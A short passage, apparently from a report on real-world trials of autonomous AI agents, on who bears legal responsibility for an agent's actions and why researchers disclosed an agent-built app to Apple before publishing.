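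An agent can't pay compensation from its own money or answer to a court, so the organisation that runs the test should sign the contracts and accept responsibility for what the agent does. It should also name a person suppliers and customers can call, and set aside money for refunds and damages owed after day 90.

Publishing the results can create risks too. Kapoor and colleagues told Apple about their app four weeks before they announced it, because a spammer could do the eight hours of set-up once and then submit many apps.
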